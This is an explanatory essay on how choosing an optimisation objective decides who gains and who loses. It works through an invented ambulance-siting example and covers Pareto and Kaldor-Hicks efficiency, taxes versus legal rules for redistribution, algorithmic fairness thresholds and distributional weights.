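# Whose efficiency counts: how the choice of what to optimise decides who gains and who pays

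## What it means to optimise, and four meanings of "efficient"

Optimisation is the use of mathematics to pick the best option from a set of possible decisions, where "best" means the highest or lowest value of some quantity that somebody chose beforehand. Logistics firms use it to route lorries, health authorities to place clinics, and engineers to fit machine-learning models by searching for the settings that minimise a measure of prediction error. The field rose to prominence during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union began planning large operations on limited budgets, from wood production to the allocation of air forces.

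People tend to call the plan that comes out of such a calculation "efficient". Part of that judgement is technical, since anyone with the data can check which of two plans better meets a given goal. But the economist Wight argues in *The Ethics Behind Efficiency* (2017) that calling something efficient means putting one goal above all others before measuring anything, and that this choice depends on values.

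It also matters who chooses the goal, because the decision-maker, who runs the system, is often not the decision subject, the person the system decides about. For example, a welfare office makes decisions about a claimant, and an ambulance service makes decisions about a man with chest pain. The office or service that picks the goal also decides which of the claimant's or patient's gains and losses count.

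### The parts of an optimisation problem

A recent textbook, *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), divides every optimisation problem into three components. The decision variables are the things that the decision-maker controls, directly or indirectly. The objective function is a formula for the decision-maker's goal, a quantity to make as large or as small as possible. The constraints are restrictions on the values that the decision variables may take. A decision that meets every constraint is feasible, and the optimal decision is the feasible one with the best value of the objective. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, give the standard form:

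maximise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, k and hⱼ(x) = 0 for j = 1, …, l

Here x is the decision, written as a list of numbers, and f is the objective function. Each g is a limit the decision must stay within, such as a budget, and each h is a condition it must meet exactly. Minimising something is the same as maximising its negative.

In an invented example, a health service has one ambulance for two districts. District A makes 900 calls and remote district B makes 100. The ambulance takes 5 minutes to reach a caller in A and 25 to reach one in B if it is stationed near A, or 8 and 12 minutes if it is stationed midway. The decision variable is the site, the constraint is that there is only one ambulance, and the usual objective would be to minimise the mean wait. The mean wait is (900 × 5 + 100 × 25) ÷ 1,000 = 7.0 minutes from the site near A and (900 × 8 + 100 × 12) ÷ 1,000 = 8.4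 minutes from the midway site, so the ambulance is stationed near A.

Laufer and colleagues find value judgements in all three parts of a problem like this. They are easiest to see in the objective, because turning a goal into a formula means deciding which benefits count, how to weigh them against each other and what to leave out. A mean over calls gives every call and every minute equal weight. A planner could instead average over the two districts, and neither choice would be a mistake. The district average is 15 minutes for the site near A and 10 for midway, so this planner would send the ambulance midway.

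Listing the options for a decision variable presumes that somebody has the power to choose among them, and the comparison covers only the options listed. Laufer and colleagues use the example of a regulatory fine. A model may represent it as a single dollar amount, although real fines result from a complicated process of bureaucracy and deliberation, and this leaves out who is in control and whether they ought to be. In the ambulance case, the list has two sites on it. A service willing to move the vehicle during the week would have a longer list. *Fairness over time in dynamic resource allocation with an application in Healthcare* (2021) treats ambulance location in roughly that way, with the aim of preventing the same people from always being the ones who lack quick service.

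Some constraints come from physics and geography, and others from decisions someone else made earlier. A dispatcher with one ambulance has to treat that number as fixed, but whoever sets the budget chooses it. *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* (2026), which simulated the ambulance service in the Italian province of Rieti, found that relocating the existing vehicles could not substitute for adding capacity. The size of Rieti's fleet was therefore at least as important a decision as where to station it.

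Constraints can also express an ethical standard, but a constraint only rules out options and gives no reason to prefer one of those left to another. Laufer and colleagues give the case of a property developer who must include a certain number of rent-stabilised flats and otherwise maximises profit. The best plan will tend to contain the minimum number of those flats. A constraint may even be trivial, leaving the answer unchanged. Suppose the ambulance service minimises the mean wait but promises that nobody will wait longer than 30 minutes. The site near A is still the best choice. If the service promises 15 minutes instead, the site near A is no longer feasible, and the service has to choose the midway site, which makes the mean wait 1.4 minutes longer.

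It matters whether a value goes into the objective or the constraints. A city can let private companies run its transport for maximum profit, on condition that they provide some access to poor neighbourhoods. Or a public agency can provide as much access as possible within a budget. Both arrangements combine access and thrift, but Laufer and colleagues point out that they may lead to vastly different levels of access. A value doesn't always belong in the objective, though, since a car designed only for safety would never move.

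*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) connects this to an old distinction in moral philosophy between judging conduct right or wrong and judging it good or bad. Complying with a norm resembles satisfying a constraint, and promoting a value resembles optimising. The paper adds that a constraint may rule out high-value options, so somebody has to evaluate the constraints too. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), a paper on frontier AI systems, describes the opposite danger. If privacy or honesty is only one term in an overall score, a system can offset a failure in it by being fluent or useful.

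Modelling is only the first stage in what Laufer and colleagues call the life cycle of an optimisation. The second is measurement, where a planner has to decide, for instance, whether the wait begins when the caller dials or when the crew sets off. The third is computing. Many problems are too hard to solve exactly, so analysts solve an easier version or accept an answer that is close to the best. If they do not report how close, others may mistake a poor plan for an optimal one. The last stage is application, where people tend to treat "optimal" as meaning "justified". Laufer and colleagues point out that swapping "maximise" for "minimise" makes the worst available decision optimal, and that any decision solves some optimisation problem if the objective is chosen to suit it and the options are narrow enough.

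### The same two sites under five objectives

The ambulance case needs no such contrivance. Five objectives that a sensible planner might propose give three different verdicts.

| Objective | Near A | Midway | Better site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait per call | 7.0 min | 8.4 min | Near A |
| Wait in the worst-served district | 25 min | 12 min | Midway |
| Share of callers reached within 6 minutes | 90% | 0% | Near A |
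| Share reached within 10 minutes | 90% | 90% | Tie |
| Share reached within 15 minutes | 90% | 100% | Midway |

The two plans tie on the 10-minute measure because it counts only whether the ambulance arrives within the limit. Moving the ambulance midway cuts the wait in B from 25 minutes to 12, but both count as misses. It also raises the wait in A from 5 minutes to 8, but both are within the limit. A service judged only on this measure would have no reason to prefer either site.

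All of these objectives have counterparts in research on where to put emergency services. *Optimizing Server Locations in Spatial Queues* (2025) describes p-median and covering models as the backbone of traditional planning. A p-median model minimises total distance or travel time, and therefore the mean, while a covering model considers which places a vehicle can reach within a set limit. A p-center model minimises the longest journey. According to the review *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021), most models for siting ambulance stations extend either a covering model or a p-center model. The mean is common in health planning more broadly. *Optimization-based strategic planning for geographical healthcare accessibility in developing countries* (2026) reviewed 56 papers, found that 42 of them treat access as a location problem, and reports that the p-median is often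 used.

The choice of time limit also matters outside toy examples. *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* compared the existing arrangement in Rieti with several alternatives at seven limits, from 10 to 60 minutes. Moving ambulances made a difference mainly at the low limits, and the effects tended to vanish at the high ones, so an official who looked only at the 60-minute figures could conclude that location hardly mattered.

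For simplicity, the invented case assumes that the ambulance is free whenever a call comes in. In practice, calls arrive at random and vehicles are often busy with earlier ones, as *Optimizing Server Locations in Spatial Queues* notes in discussing the classic models. Longer drives keep a vehicle busy for longer, so the real gap between the two sites could differ from the one in the table.

### Four meanings of "efficient"

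Someone who calls the site near A "more efficient" could mean at least four things, and the claim is not true in every sense.

Managers and finance ministries mostly use "efficiency" to mean output per unit of cost to one organisation. HM Treasury's *Government Efficiency Framework (GEF) summary*, which sets the definition for British government departments, describes it as spending less for the same or greater outputs, or getting higher outputs for the same spending. Cutting costs with the intention of achieving less does not qualify. The longer document, HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework*, gives the example of a call centre that can handle its target of 5,000 queries a day with half the staff because it has automated the logging and sorting of calls. If an ambulance caller's wait is all driving time, the site near A does well by this standard, because the crew drives 7,000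 minutes to reach its 1,000 callers, one sixth less than the 8,400 minutes from midway. The standard does not measure whether that is good for anyone else. Wight notes that compulsory rest breaks for lorry drivers reduce the miles driven per hour of labour, and that societies impose them anyway for safety.

Economists usually start from a different idea, which comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. *The Economic Analysis of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines one state of the world as better than another if everyone considers it at least as good and at least one person strictly prefers it. A change of that kind is a Pareto improvement, and an arrangement is Pareto efficient when no such improvement remains. The criterion's great attraction is that nobody needs to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, but it is little help in placing the ambulance.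 Moving from midway to A saves each caller in A 3 minutes but adds 13 minutes for each caller in B, so it is not a Pareto improvement. Moving back isn't one either, because callers in A would wait longer. If these are the only two sites, both are Pareto efficient. The criterion would rule out a third site with waits of 9 and 26 minutes, which is worse for everyone than either of these, but it can't decide between the two.

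The economists who built on Pareto knew this. Hicks (1939) wrote in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that there will be an indefinite number of possible optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth. Amartya Sen said more bluntly that a society can be "Pareto-optimal and still be perfectly disgusting" (quoted in Wight).

Since almost every real policy hurts someone, a test that forbids all losses would forbid almost every policy. A less strict test came out of an argument about the Corn Laws, the British restrictions on grain imports that Parliament repealed in 1846. As the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the gain to the community from repeal exceeded the loss to landlords only on the assumption that the people affected were equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that repeal could be justified without comparing people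 in this way, by showing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Hicks took up the idea the same year, and it is now called the Kaldor-Hicks criterion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formal version, a distribution X is superior to a distribution Y if redistributing X could produce a third distribution, Z, that is Pareto-preferred to Y.

The move from midway to A passes this test if every minute counts equally. Callers in A gain 900 × 3 = 2,700 minutes and callers in B lose 100 × 13 = 1,300, a net gain of 1,400. Callers can't transfer minutes, so the compensation would have to be money. If each minute is worth £1 to whoever is waiting, the callers in A could pay those in B £1,300 to make up for the longer wait and still be better off by the equivalent of £1,400. In the encyclopedia's notation, Y is the midway site, X is the site near A, and Z is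 the site near A plus the payment. Z leaves the callers in B no worse off than under Y and the callers in A better off.

X passes the test as long as Z is possible, so the service may move the ambulance, pay nobody, and still describe the change as efficient in the Kaldor-Hicks sense. Hicks acknowledged that compensation had usually not been given, and that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". The result also depends on the price of a minute. If callers in B would need £3 for each extra minute, their loss would be £3,900 and the move would fail the test. Economists commonly take such prices from willingness to pay, the most money that a person would give for a benefit, which depends partly on how much money the person has. Counting every minute at the same rate is also a choice. Hicks remarked, about an older way of adding up satisfactions, that equal weights are "just one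 possible system of weights like the rest".

In the fourth and most ambitious meaning, an efficient choice is the one with the highest social welfare. A social welfare function is the rule that turns everyone's wellbeing into a single score, which might be the sum or the level of the worst-off person. *Enhancing Accessibility of Rural Populations through Vehicle-based Services* (2024) notes that a utilitarian would place a service closest to the greatest number of people, whereas the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle would direct the greatest benefit to the least well off. If all else about the callers is equal, the ambulance goes midway under the second rule.

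The sum is less predictable, because someone has to convert minutes of waiting into wellbeing. If each minute does the same harm, the total harm is 7,000 units for the site near A and 8,400 for the midway site, so the site near A is better. But harm may grow faster than the wait. Suppose it grows with the square of the wait, so that 20 minutes is four times as bad as 10. The total harm is then 900 × 25 + 100 × 625 = 85,000 for the site near A and 900 × 64 + 100 × 144 = 72,000 for the midway site. The midway site now does less harm, even though every caller still counts equally. How harm grows with the wait is partly a medical question, but choosing the social welfare function that combines those harms is a moral one, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the function's structure determines whose wellbeing takes precedence when interests conflict. A society cannot make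 that choice by maximising social welfare, so it needs some other procedure, such as a vote.

### How a cost escapes the objective

A manager can therefore accurately report that the move to A was efficient in driving minutes, even though people in B are waiting twice as long. Their loss was at least in the data, but losses are often harder to find. Laufer and colleagues warn of objectives that omit harms to some populations or "de-value" them, and of harms to people outside the organisation who may not know that it affects them, such as those living downstream of a polluting factory. We can use these warnings to distinguish three ways an objective can fail to account for a harm.

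It may be left out of the formula. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles may switch to a supplier with dangerous working conditions. Laufer and colleagues observe that the omission could be careless or deliberate, and that nobody can tell which from the optimisation problem alone. An omitted harm can even improve the score. If half the callers in B lose patience with 25-minute waits and start driving themselves to hospital, B's calls fall from 100 to 50 and the mean wait drops from 7.0 minutes to about 6.1, although the ambulance reaches nobody any sooner.

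An objective may also include a loss but give it too little weight. If long waits do more harm per minute than short ones, an objective that counts B's twenty-fifth minute of waiting the same as A's fifth undervalues B's loss.

Or the cost may fall outside the boundary of the problem, on somebody the decision-maker was never asked to consider. Economists call this an external cost. If a neighbouring county's crew began to take B's calls, the first service's figures would improve and the neighbour would pay for it. *Efficiency reporting* (2025), a paper for the Financial Reporting Advisory Board (FRAB), says that under British official guidance an efficiency saving should not be a "cost shunt" that raises costs in other parts of the public sector. This rule widens the boundary from the department to the whole public sector, but families and private firms are still outside it. They have to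 rely on a second rule, that a saving should not harm outputs or outcomes, which protects them only if the department measures the outcome that matters to them. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) says modellers should ask who else their objectives and constraints might affect.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what a decision-maker should do, and there are four main positions. The first is to maximise the total and deal with the losers separately, by putting the ambulance near A and compensating B through taxes or other public spending. The second is to give more weight to gains that go to people who are badly off. The third is to rule out some losses whatever the total, which would exclude any site that leaves a caller waiting 25 minutes. The fourth is to ask first who controls the objective, and whether the residents of B had any say in the decision to minimise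 the mean.

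## The case for maximising the total and compensating losers separately

If a minute is worth £1, an ambulance service that chooses the midway site for B's sake gives up £2,700 of benefit to callers in A to protect £1,300 of benefit to callers in B. People who favour maximising the total think this is a poor way to help B. The service could station the ambulance near A, and the government could tax A to pay B's callers somewhat more than £1,300. Both districts would then be better off than with the midway site, so even someone who cares only about B should want the ambulance near A.

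### Why Kaldor and Hicks separated the two questions

Nineteenth-century utilitarians thought an observer could in theory measure satisfaction, like weight, and add it up across people. Most economists later abandoned the idea because nobody found an accepted way to measure it, as Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*. By the 1930s some had concluded that economists, as scientists, could not recommend policies at all.

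Hicks compared judging what is good for society to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles. An investigator could use his own thermometer by deciding for himself what was good, but Hicks thought that was work for prophets and social reformers. Averaging the readings would bring back the problem of choosing how much weight to give each person. Kaldor's test avoids both problems because it relies only on what each person would accept in exchange for a change.

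Kaldor called it "a political question" whether landlords should be compensated after the repeal of the Corn Laws. The example helps his case because the losers were landowners and the winners were people who bought bread. A rule that always required compensation would have made the bread buyers pay the landowners.

Hicks argued in 1941 that if a community made every change that passed the test and no others, almost everyone would very probably be better off after enough time, because people who lost from one change would gain from others. Suppose two districts face 100 decisions, each of which brings £3 to one district, chosen at random, and costs the other £2. Each district can expect to gain £50 overall and has about a 98% chance of ending up no worse off than it began.

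However, the argument depends heavily on chance to spread the losses. If B is small and remote and every decision favours whichever side has more callers, B could lose all 100 times and end up £200 down while A gains £300. Hicks's reasoning therefore suits a varied series of policies better than it suits one objective function that a computer applies to the same people every day.

### The double distortion argument

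A government that can redistribute through taxes doesn't have to rely on losses evening out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argued that a rule which takes more from people as they earn more discourages work just as much as a tax does, and causes a second kind of waste. They were replying to the common worry that taxes discourage work, so governments redistribute less than they would like and should use other rules to make up some of the difference.

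In their example, the efficient rule makes whoever causes an accident pay for exactly the harm done. Each person then expects to bear $1,000 in accident costs, counting precautions, injuries and damages paid, less damages received. If courts instead charge rich injurers more than the harm and poor ones less, someone with no income gains $500, someone earning $100,000 loses $1,000, and the effect changes linearly with income between those two levels. There is also a 20% tax on income above $10,000, and people below that level receive 20% of the shortfall.

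| Income | Accident costs, redistributive rule | Tax | Total | Accident costs, efficient rule | New tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | −$2,000 | −$1,500 | $1,000 | −$2,500 | −$1,500 |
| $50,000 | $1,250 | $8,000 | $9,250 | $1,000 | $8,250 | $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 |

Under the redistributive rule, a person who earns an extra dollar pays 20 cents in tax and expects to pay another 1.5 cents in accident costs, so the incentive to work is the same as under a 21.5% income tax. But the rule also leads the rich to take too much care and the poor too little. If incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, that waste comes to $250 per person.

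The government can do better by restoring the efficient rule and raising the tax rate to 21.5%, with a larger payment at the bottom. As the last column shows, people at every income bear the same total burden as before, so nobody has a reason to work more or less. Revenue rises from $8,000 to $8,250 a head because the waste is gone, and everyone is better off if the government gives each person the extra $250.

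Kaplow and Shavell add that taxes reach the whole population, whereas few people are ever party to a lawsuit, and that some plaintiffs are richer than the people they sue. They also argue that when a contract rule favours buyers, sellers tend to recover the cost through higher prices. They concede in a footnote that a real tax change would not make everyone better off, since a few people might lose.

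The argument holds even if the tax system starts out imperfect, but only if somebody changes the tax when the rule changes. Without the new tax, restoring the efficient rule would cost the person with no income $500.

### Accurate predictions and separate thresholds

A similar division of labour is possible inside an algorithm. Many automated systems make what economists call screening decisions, which select a few people from a larger pool based on a prediction, such as which applicants will graduate or which defendants will miss a court date. Computer scientists have often tried to make such systems fair by restricting the predictor, for example by hiding race from it or requiring it to select equal shares of each group. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator", the method that produces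 the predictions. In their view, the designer should build the most accurate predictor possible and pursue equity when deciding how to use its output, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group.

Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a paper with the same main title, writes the problem as

maximise Σ φ(g) ω(g, x) a(g, x) F(g, x), subject to Σ a(g, x) F(g, x) ≤ K

where the sums run over groups g and characteristics x. Here ω is the expected benefit from selecting a person, F is the share of people of that type, K is the number of places, and a is 1 for people who get a place and 0 for everyone else. The weight φ expresses how much the planner values a benefit to each group. The best plan is to select anyone whose weighted benefit φω is above some common level c, which amounts to a threshold of c/φ for each group. If c is 0.60 and the weights are 1 for the advantaged group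 and 1.25 for the disadvantaged one, the thresholds are 0.60 and 0.48. The planner's values affect only φ, and a less accurate estimate of ω would just make it harder to find the right people in both groups.

Hiding group membership from a predictor can hurt the group this is supposed to protect. Suppose applicants with a test score of 600 have a 60% chance of graduating if they had private coaching and a 70% chance if they did not, and most disadvantaged applicants had none. A predictor that can't tell the groups apart gives everyone with that score an estimate between 60% and 70%, which underrates most of the disadvantaged applicants. In an empirical example on college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency.

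Biased data do not necessarily change the advice either. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) consider an employer who measures productivity using performance reviews that may be unfair to one group. As long as the reviews contain some information about productivity, the employer should use them to rank people within each group, then correct for the suspected bias by lowering the threshold for the group the reviews may disadvantage. To do this, the employer needs some idea of how large the bias is.

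Work by computer scientists supports part of this argument. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that threshold rules maximise the decision-maker's immediate utility under three common definitions of fairness, and that meeting those definitions generally requires race-specific thresholds. According to *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), the best available trade-offs between fairness and performance depend on the population, the utility functions and the fairness measure, and are the same whether a designer adjusts the data, the training or the final decisions. In one of its examples, training an algorithm with a fairness requirement produced group-specific thresholds even though the algorithm was not given the protected attribute. So a designer who restricts training may end up with much the same rule as one who sets separate thresholds. Gans thinks separate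 thresholds still have an advantage, because an organisation has to defend them openly and can't just call its algorithm "fair by design".

A threshold changes who gets the place, whereas a tax payment compensates people afterwards. But both methods have a second step that a decision-maker can skip. An organisation that builds the accurate predictor and then applies one cut-off to everybody has completed only the step that serves its own objective. Sometimes the law rules out the second step. In 2023 the United States Supreme Court largely ended race-conscious college admissions, so most American colleges can't set the separate thresholds that the theory recommends.

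The result also depends on the organisation wanting what society wants. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* that hospitals and insurers may maximise profit while society cares about patients' health. Their model of regulation covers a different conflict, in which some firms discriminate on purpose. In this model, if a regulator can inspect the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, it should let firms use any characteristic that helps prediction. If it can't, it does better to restrict which characteristics they use, much as existing discrimination law does.

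### When a change and its reversal both pass

The argument so far assumes that an analyst can tell which option has the larger total. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the compensation test can approve a change and then approve undoing it. In an invented example of this, Adam likes a loaf of bread twice as much as a bottle of wine, and Eve likes a bottle twice as much as a loaf. The scores below only rank what each person likes, and nobody needs to compare Adam's with Eve's.

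| | Adam's goods | Eve's goods | Adam's score | Eve's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 2 loaves | 8 loaves, 4 bottles | 4 | 16 |
| Plan Y | 4 loaves, 8 bottles | 2 bottles | 16 | 4 |

Moving from X to Y helps Adam and hurts Eve. The move passes the compensation test because Adam could give Eve 6 of his bottles, which would bring her back to 16 and leave him with 10, still better than his original 4. Moving back from Y to X helps Eve and hurts Adam, but it also passes, because she could give him 6 loaves, which would bring him back to 16 and leave her with 10. In each direction the winner has plenty of what the loser likes best, so the winner can compensate the loser by giving up only part of the gain.

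Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that the result still depends on how the goods are divided under each plan, and wanted to compare every division that each plan makes possible. These repairs remove the contradiction, but Choi notes in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* (2023) that they also leave more pairs of policies unranked. X and Y are one such pair. Feldman describes a related fault that Boadway found in 1974 in the version that adds up money values. The sum can be positive even when two options only divide the same goods differently and neither can beat the other on the original test.

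How much Scitovsky's paradox matters depends on the size of the decision. Feldman explains that the paradox disappears if there is only one good or if relative prices stay the same, which cost-benefit studies normally assume. Choi thinks most policies have little effect on relative prices. Moving an ambulance a few miles won't change the price of bread, so the paradox is a much more serious problem for a national trade policy than for most algorithms.

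A smaller decision can still depend on its starting point, because people often want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Choi cites Duncan Kennedy's example of two people in a desert with one life-saving glass of water. Whoever has the glass will refuse any offer for it, so the "efficient" owner is whoever already has it. Suppose callers in both districts would pay £1 to save a minute but want £3 to lose one. Callers in A would pay £2,700 to move the ambulance from midway to A, but callers in B would want £3,900 to accept the move. Callers in B would pay £1,300 to move it back, but callers in A would want £8,100. Neither move passes, so the ambulance stays wherever it already is.

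Choi replies that an analyst who holds everything else fixed still gets a definite answer, which may be a useful approximation to welfare. This answers the objection that efficiency is incoherent, but it gives B no reason to accept the existing site as the baseline.

### Whether a larger total is worth anything by itself

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a more basic objection in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). In his example, Derek is poor and would sell a book for $2, while Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, total wealth rises by $1 because the book now belongs to someone who would pay more for it. Dworkin denied that this makes society better in any respect, so in his view there is no gain to weigh against the injustice to Derek.

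If Amartya had bought the book for $2.50, both men would have gained. The payment makes the sale attractive, but the compensation test doesn't require it. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner once suggested that wealth might be an end in itself, but eventually conceded that maximising it was only a practical means to maximising welfare. Choi reports that this is now the standard justification among legal economists, and accepts that wealth maximisation should be abandoned if it fails to serve welfare. The defence of maximising the total therefore depends mostly on whether taxes are the better way to help people who lose.

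### When people respond differently to the same rule

Sanchirico (1997), in *Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity*, accepts that courts should not set damages according to a person's income, but denies that they should therefore ignore distribution. In Kaplow and Shavell's model everyone is equally good at avoiding accidents, so the accident rule could do little to tell people apart. Sanchirico lets this ability vary. If well-off people tend to cause more accidents, a court can raise damages for everyone, and money will flow on average from the better off to the worse off. Because damages do not rise with a person's income, the rule does not discourage work in the way Kaplow and Shavell describe.

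Higher damages still make people too careful, but a small departure from the efficient level wastes very little because, as Sanchirico puts it, "mountains are flat at the top". The waste grows roughly with the square of the departure, while the transfer grows in proportion to it. If damages 10% above the harm waste £1 a head, damages 1% above it waste about a penny but still transfer a tenth as much. Some departure is therefore worthwhile for anyone who cares at all about equality, unless accident-proneness and wellbeing are uncorrelated. In Sanchirico's numerical example, where productive people tend to be less effective at taking care, the best level of damages is about 145% of the harm.

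Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, accept Sanchirico's mathematics but deny that it generally favours the poor. Suppose that rich people's yachts collide with poor people's fishing boats, and that some yacht owners are clumsy. The clumsy owners are worse off than other yacht owners, and the tax office can't identify them. Sanchirico's reasoning then recommends *lower* damages, which help the clumsy rich, along with a more redistributive income tax to make up the fishermen's loss. To know whether to raise or lower damages, a court would need to know the correlation between two abilities that nobody can observe directly. Kaplow and Shavell add that a court trying to make a small correction could easily overshoot and do more harm than good.

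Sanchirico had answered part of this in advance. Governments set income taxes without perfect information too, and a critic has to show that the best guess at an adjustment is worse than no adjustment. But his own example suggests that the adjustment may make little difference. Raising damages by 45% reduced the standard deviation of total wellbeing only from 5,622 to 5,620. He did not intend this as a calculation for a real economy, but it shows that an adjustment can be right in principle and still have barely noticeable effects.

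Usher (2011), in *Why the Legal System is Not Necessarily Less Efficient*, compares the "price" of redistributing through legal rules and through taxes, meaning what the rich lose for each dollar the poor gain. If a system that costs the poor $5 and the rich $25 replaces parking fines that cost everyone $10, the rich lose $15 for every $5 the poor gain, a price of $3. In Usher's model of taxation, where people spend money to hide their income, the price of a transfer from the richest person to the poorest is 1/(1 − 2t) at tax rate t. This is $1 with no tax and $3 at a rate of one third. If hiding income is twice as costly, the price doesn't reach $3 until the rate is two thirds.

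Usher still considers a fine that rises with income a bad idea, because it acts as an extra income tax and the double distortion argument applies to it in full. But he argues that the argument fails for rules that move a fixed sum or reassign property rights, and that these make up most of what people mean by redistributive law. For those rules, the choice between law and taxation depends on which costs less. The ambulance's location is more like these rules than like the fine. A caller in B who gets a pay rise waits as long as before, so choosing the midway site doesn't tax earnings.

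### What taxes and transfers would have to do

The most common complaint about the compensation test is that the compensation seldom arrives. Replying to Zachary Liscow's charge that efficiency favours the rich, Choi argues that people should look at how the government raises money as well as how it spends it. By his figures, taxpayers in the bottom half of the American income distribution pay an average of 4% of their income in federal income tax, and those in the top tenth pay 21.5%. A national park may therefore leave the poor better off even if the rich enjoy it more, because the rich pay so much more towards it. Choi admits that no member of Congress will raise the top rate by 0.001% to offset a single regulation, but he expects new spending to be funded in roughly the same way as existing spending.

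That defence is reasonable for parks, but it doesn't help with a decision that involves no new spending. Choi acknowledges that the source of funds is not an issue when the question is about legal rules. Moving an existing ambulance from midway to A creates no tax bill for A, and the ordinary budget process doesn't compensate B for the 1,300 minutes it loses.

The ambulance service could therefore ignore distribution only if the tax and transfer system met several conditions. Money would have to make up for the loss, which is plausible for an hour wasted in a queue but much less so for a cardiac arrest 25 minutes from help. Raising the money would also have to cost little enough that A still gained. Compensating B in full takes £1,300, and A gains £2,700, so the plan leaves A worse off if each pound of compensation costs A more than about £2.08 in tax and lost output.

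The government would need to know about the loss too. Even Kaplow and Shavell want analysts to study who gains and who loses from a rule, because the people who set taxes may not find out otherwise. In their view, an agency can leave distribution out of its objective, but somebody still has to measure it. Distribution is harder to measure when an agency publishes only its mean waiting time.

The government would also have to be able to find the losers. Kaplow and Shavell contrast clumsy people, whom the tax office can't identify, with blind people, whom it can help directly. The government could find residents of B by their addresses and send them money. But a benefit claimant whom an algorithm wrongly flags as a fraud may have the same income as a neighbour whose payments arrive on time, so an income tax can't compensate her without also paying the neighbour. Officials could compensate her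 separately only if they knew the flag was wrong, and then they could simply remove it.

Finally, someone with the power to compensate the losers has to do it. A finance ministry can change a tax in the same budget that changes an agency's objective, but an ambulance service can only ask others to pay compensation. A private firm cannot change taxes, and although it can compensate people itself, those payments become one of the costs it is trying to minimise.

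## The case for weighting gains by who receives them

An ambulance service that doesn't expect anyone else to compensate the losers can account for who gains and who loses in its own objective. The usual method is a distributional weight, a multiplier that makes a pound count for more when it goes to a poorer person.

As before, moving the ambulance from midway to A fails the compensation test if a minute is worth £1 to callers in A and £3 to callers in B, because A gains £2,700 and B loses £3,900. If those values differ because B is a wealthy village whose residents earn three times as much as people in A, the ambulance stays midway only because people in B have more money to offer.

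### When willingness to pay favours the rich

*Is Efficiency Biased?* (Liscow 2018) argues that this happens often but not always. It sorts efficient policies by how a person's share of a public benefit, such as clean air or safe roads, changes as their income rises. A policy is rich-biased if maximising willingness to pay gives people more of the benefit as they get richer, poor-biased if it gives them less, and neutral if income makes no difference.

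In one of Liscow's examples, a factory pollutes its neighbour and could stop by fitting scrubbers for $5,000. If the neighbour is a laundromat that would otherwise need a $10,000 air purifier, the efficient rule makes the factory liable, so the factory fits the scrubbers. The laundromat owner's income is irrelevant, because $10,000 of profit is worth $10,000 to anybody. If the neighbour is instead a homeowner whose health suffers, a rich one might pay $10,000 for clean air and a poor one only $2,500. The efficient rule therefore protects the rich homeowner for free and leaves the poor one to breathe the smoke without compensation.

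Poor-biased policies exist but are rare. A poor city might pay more for extra buses than a rich city of the same size, because most people in the rich city would rather drive. Richer people will pay more for most other things, including their own safety. Liscow cites an analysis for the US Environmental Protection Agency in which the amount people would pay to avoid a risk of death rose by 70% to 110% when their income doubled. On those figures, it would be efficient to spend about twice as much to save someone who earns $120,000 as to save someone who earns $60,000. The agency did not use different values for different incomes, however.

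Hicks's argument that gains and losses even out over many decisions is plausible for neutral policies, where the winner may be rich one time and poor the next. It is weaker for rich-biased policies, where the method favours the rich each time. Using one value for everybody within a programme only partly solves this, because the bias can reappear between programmes. Rich people are more likely to live long enough to get Alzheimer's disease, and malaria mostly affects the poor, so a government that follows willingness to pay will spend more on curing Alzheimer's, even if it gives both cures away.

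None of this would matter much if taxes later restored the balance, and Liscow doesn't claim to know how often they do. When American state courts ordered more spending on schools, which mostly helped poor families, governments did not offset the gain through taxes or other spending, even decades later. But when courts ordered more spending on prisons, states appear to have paid for it by cutting programmes for people on low incomes. Delay also reduces the value of compensation. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 46 cents today.

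Liscow proposes a fairly modest remedy. If a policy is rich-biased and nobody is likely to offset its effects, the agency should treat rich and poor alike, even though this is inefficient. Otherwise it should keep the efficient policy. In the ambulance example, equal treatment would mean giving every minute the same value, which sends the ambulance back to A. Distributional weights go further, because they start from what people would pay and then adjust each pound according to who gains or loses it.

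### How a weight works

The standard formula is

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^μ

The reference income is a benchmark such as the national median, and μ is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If μ is 0, every pound counts the same. If μ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if μ is 1.4, it is worth about 38% as much.

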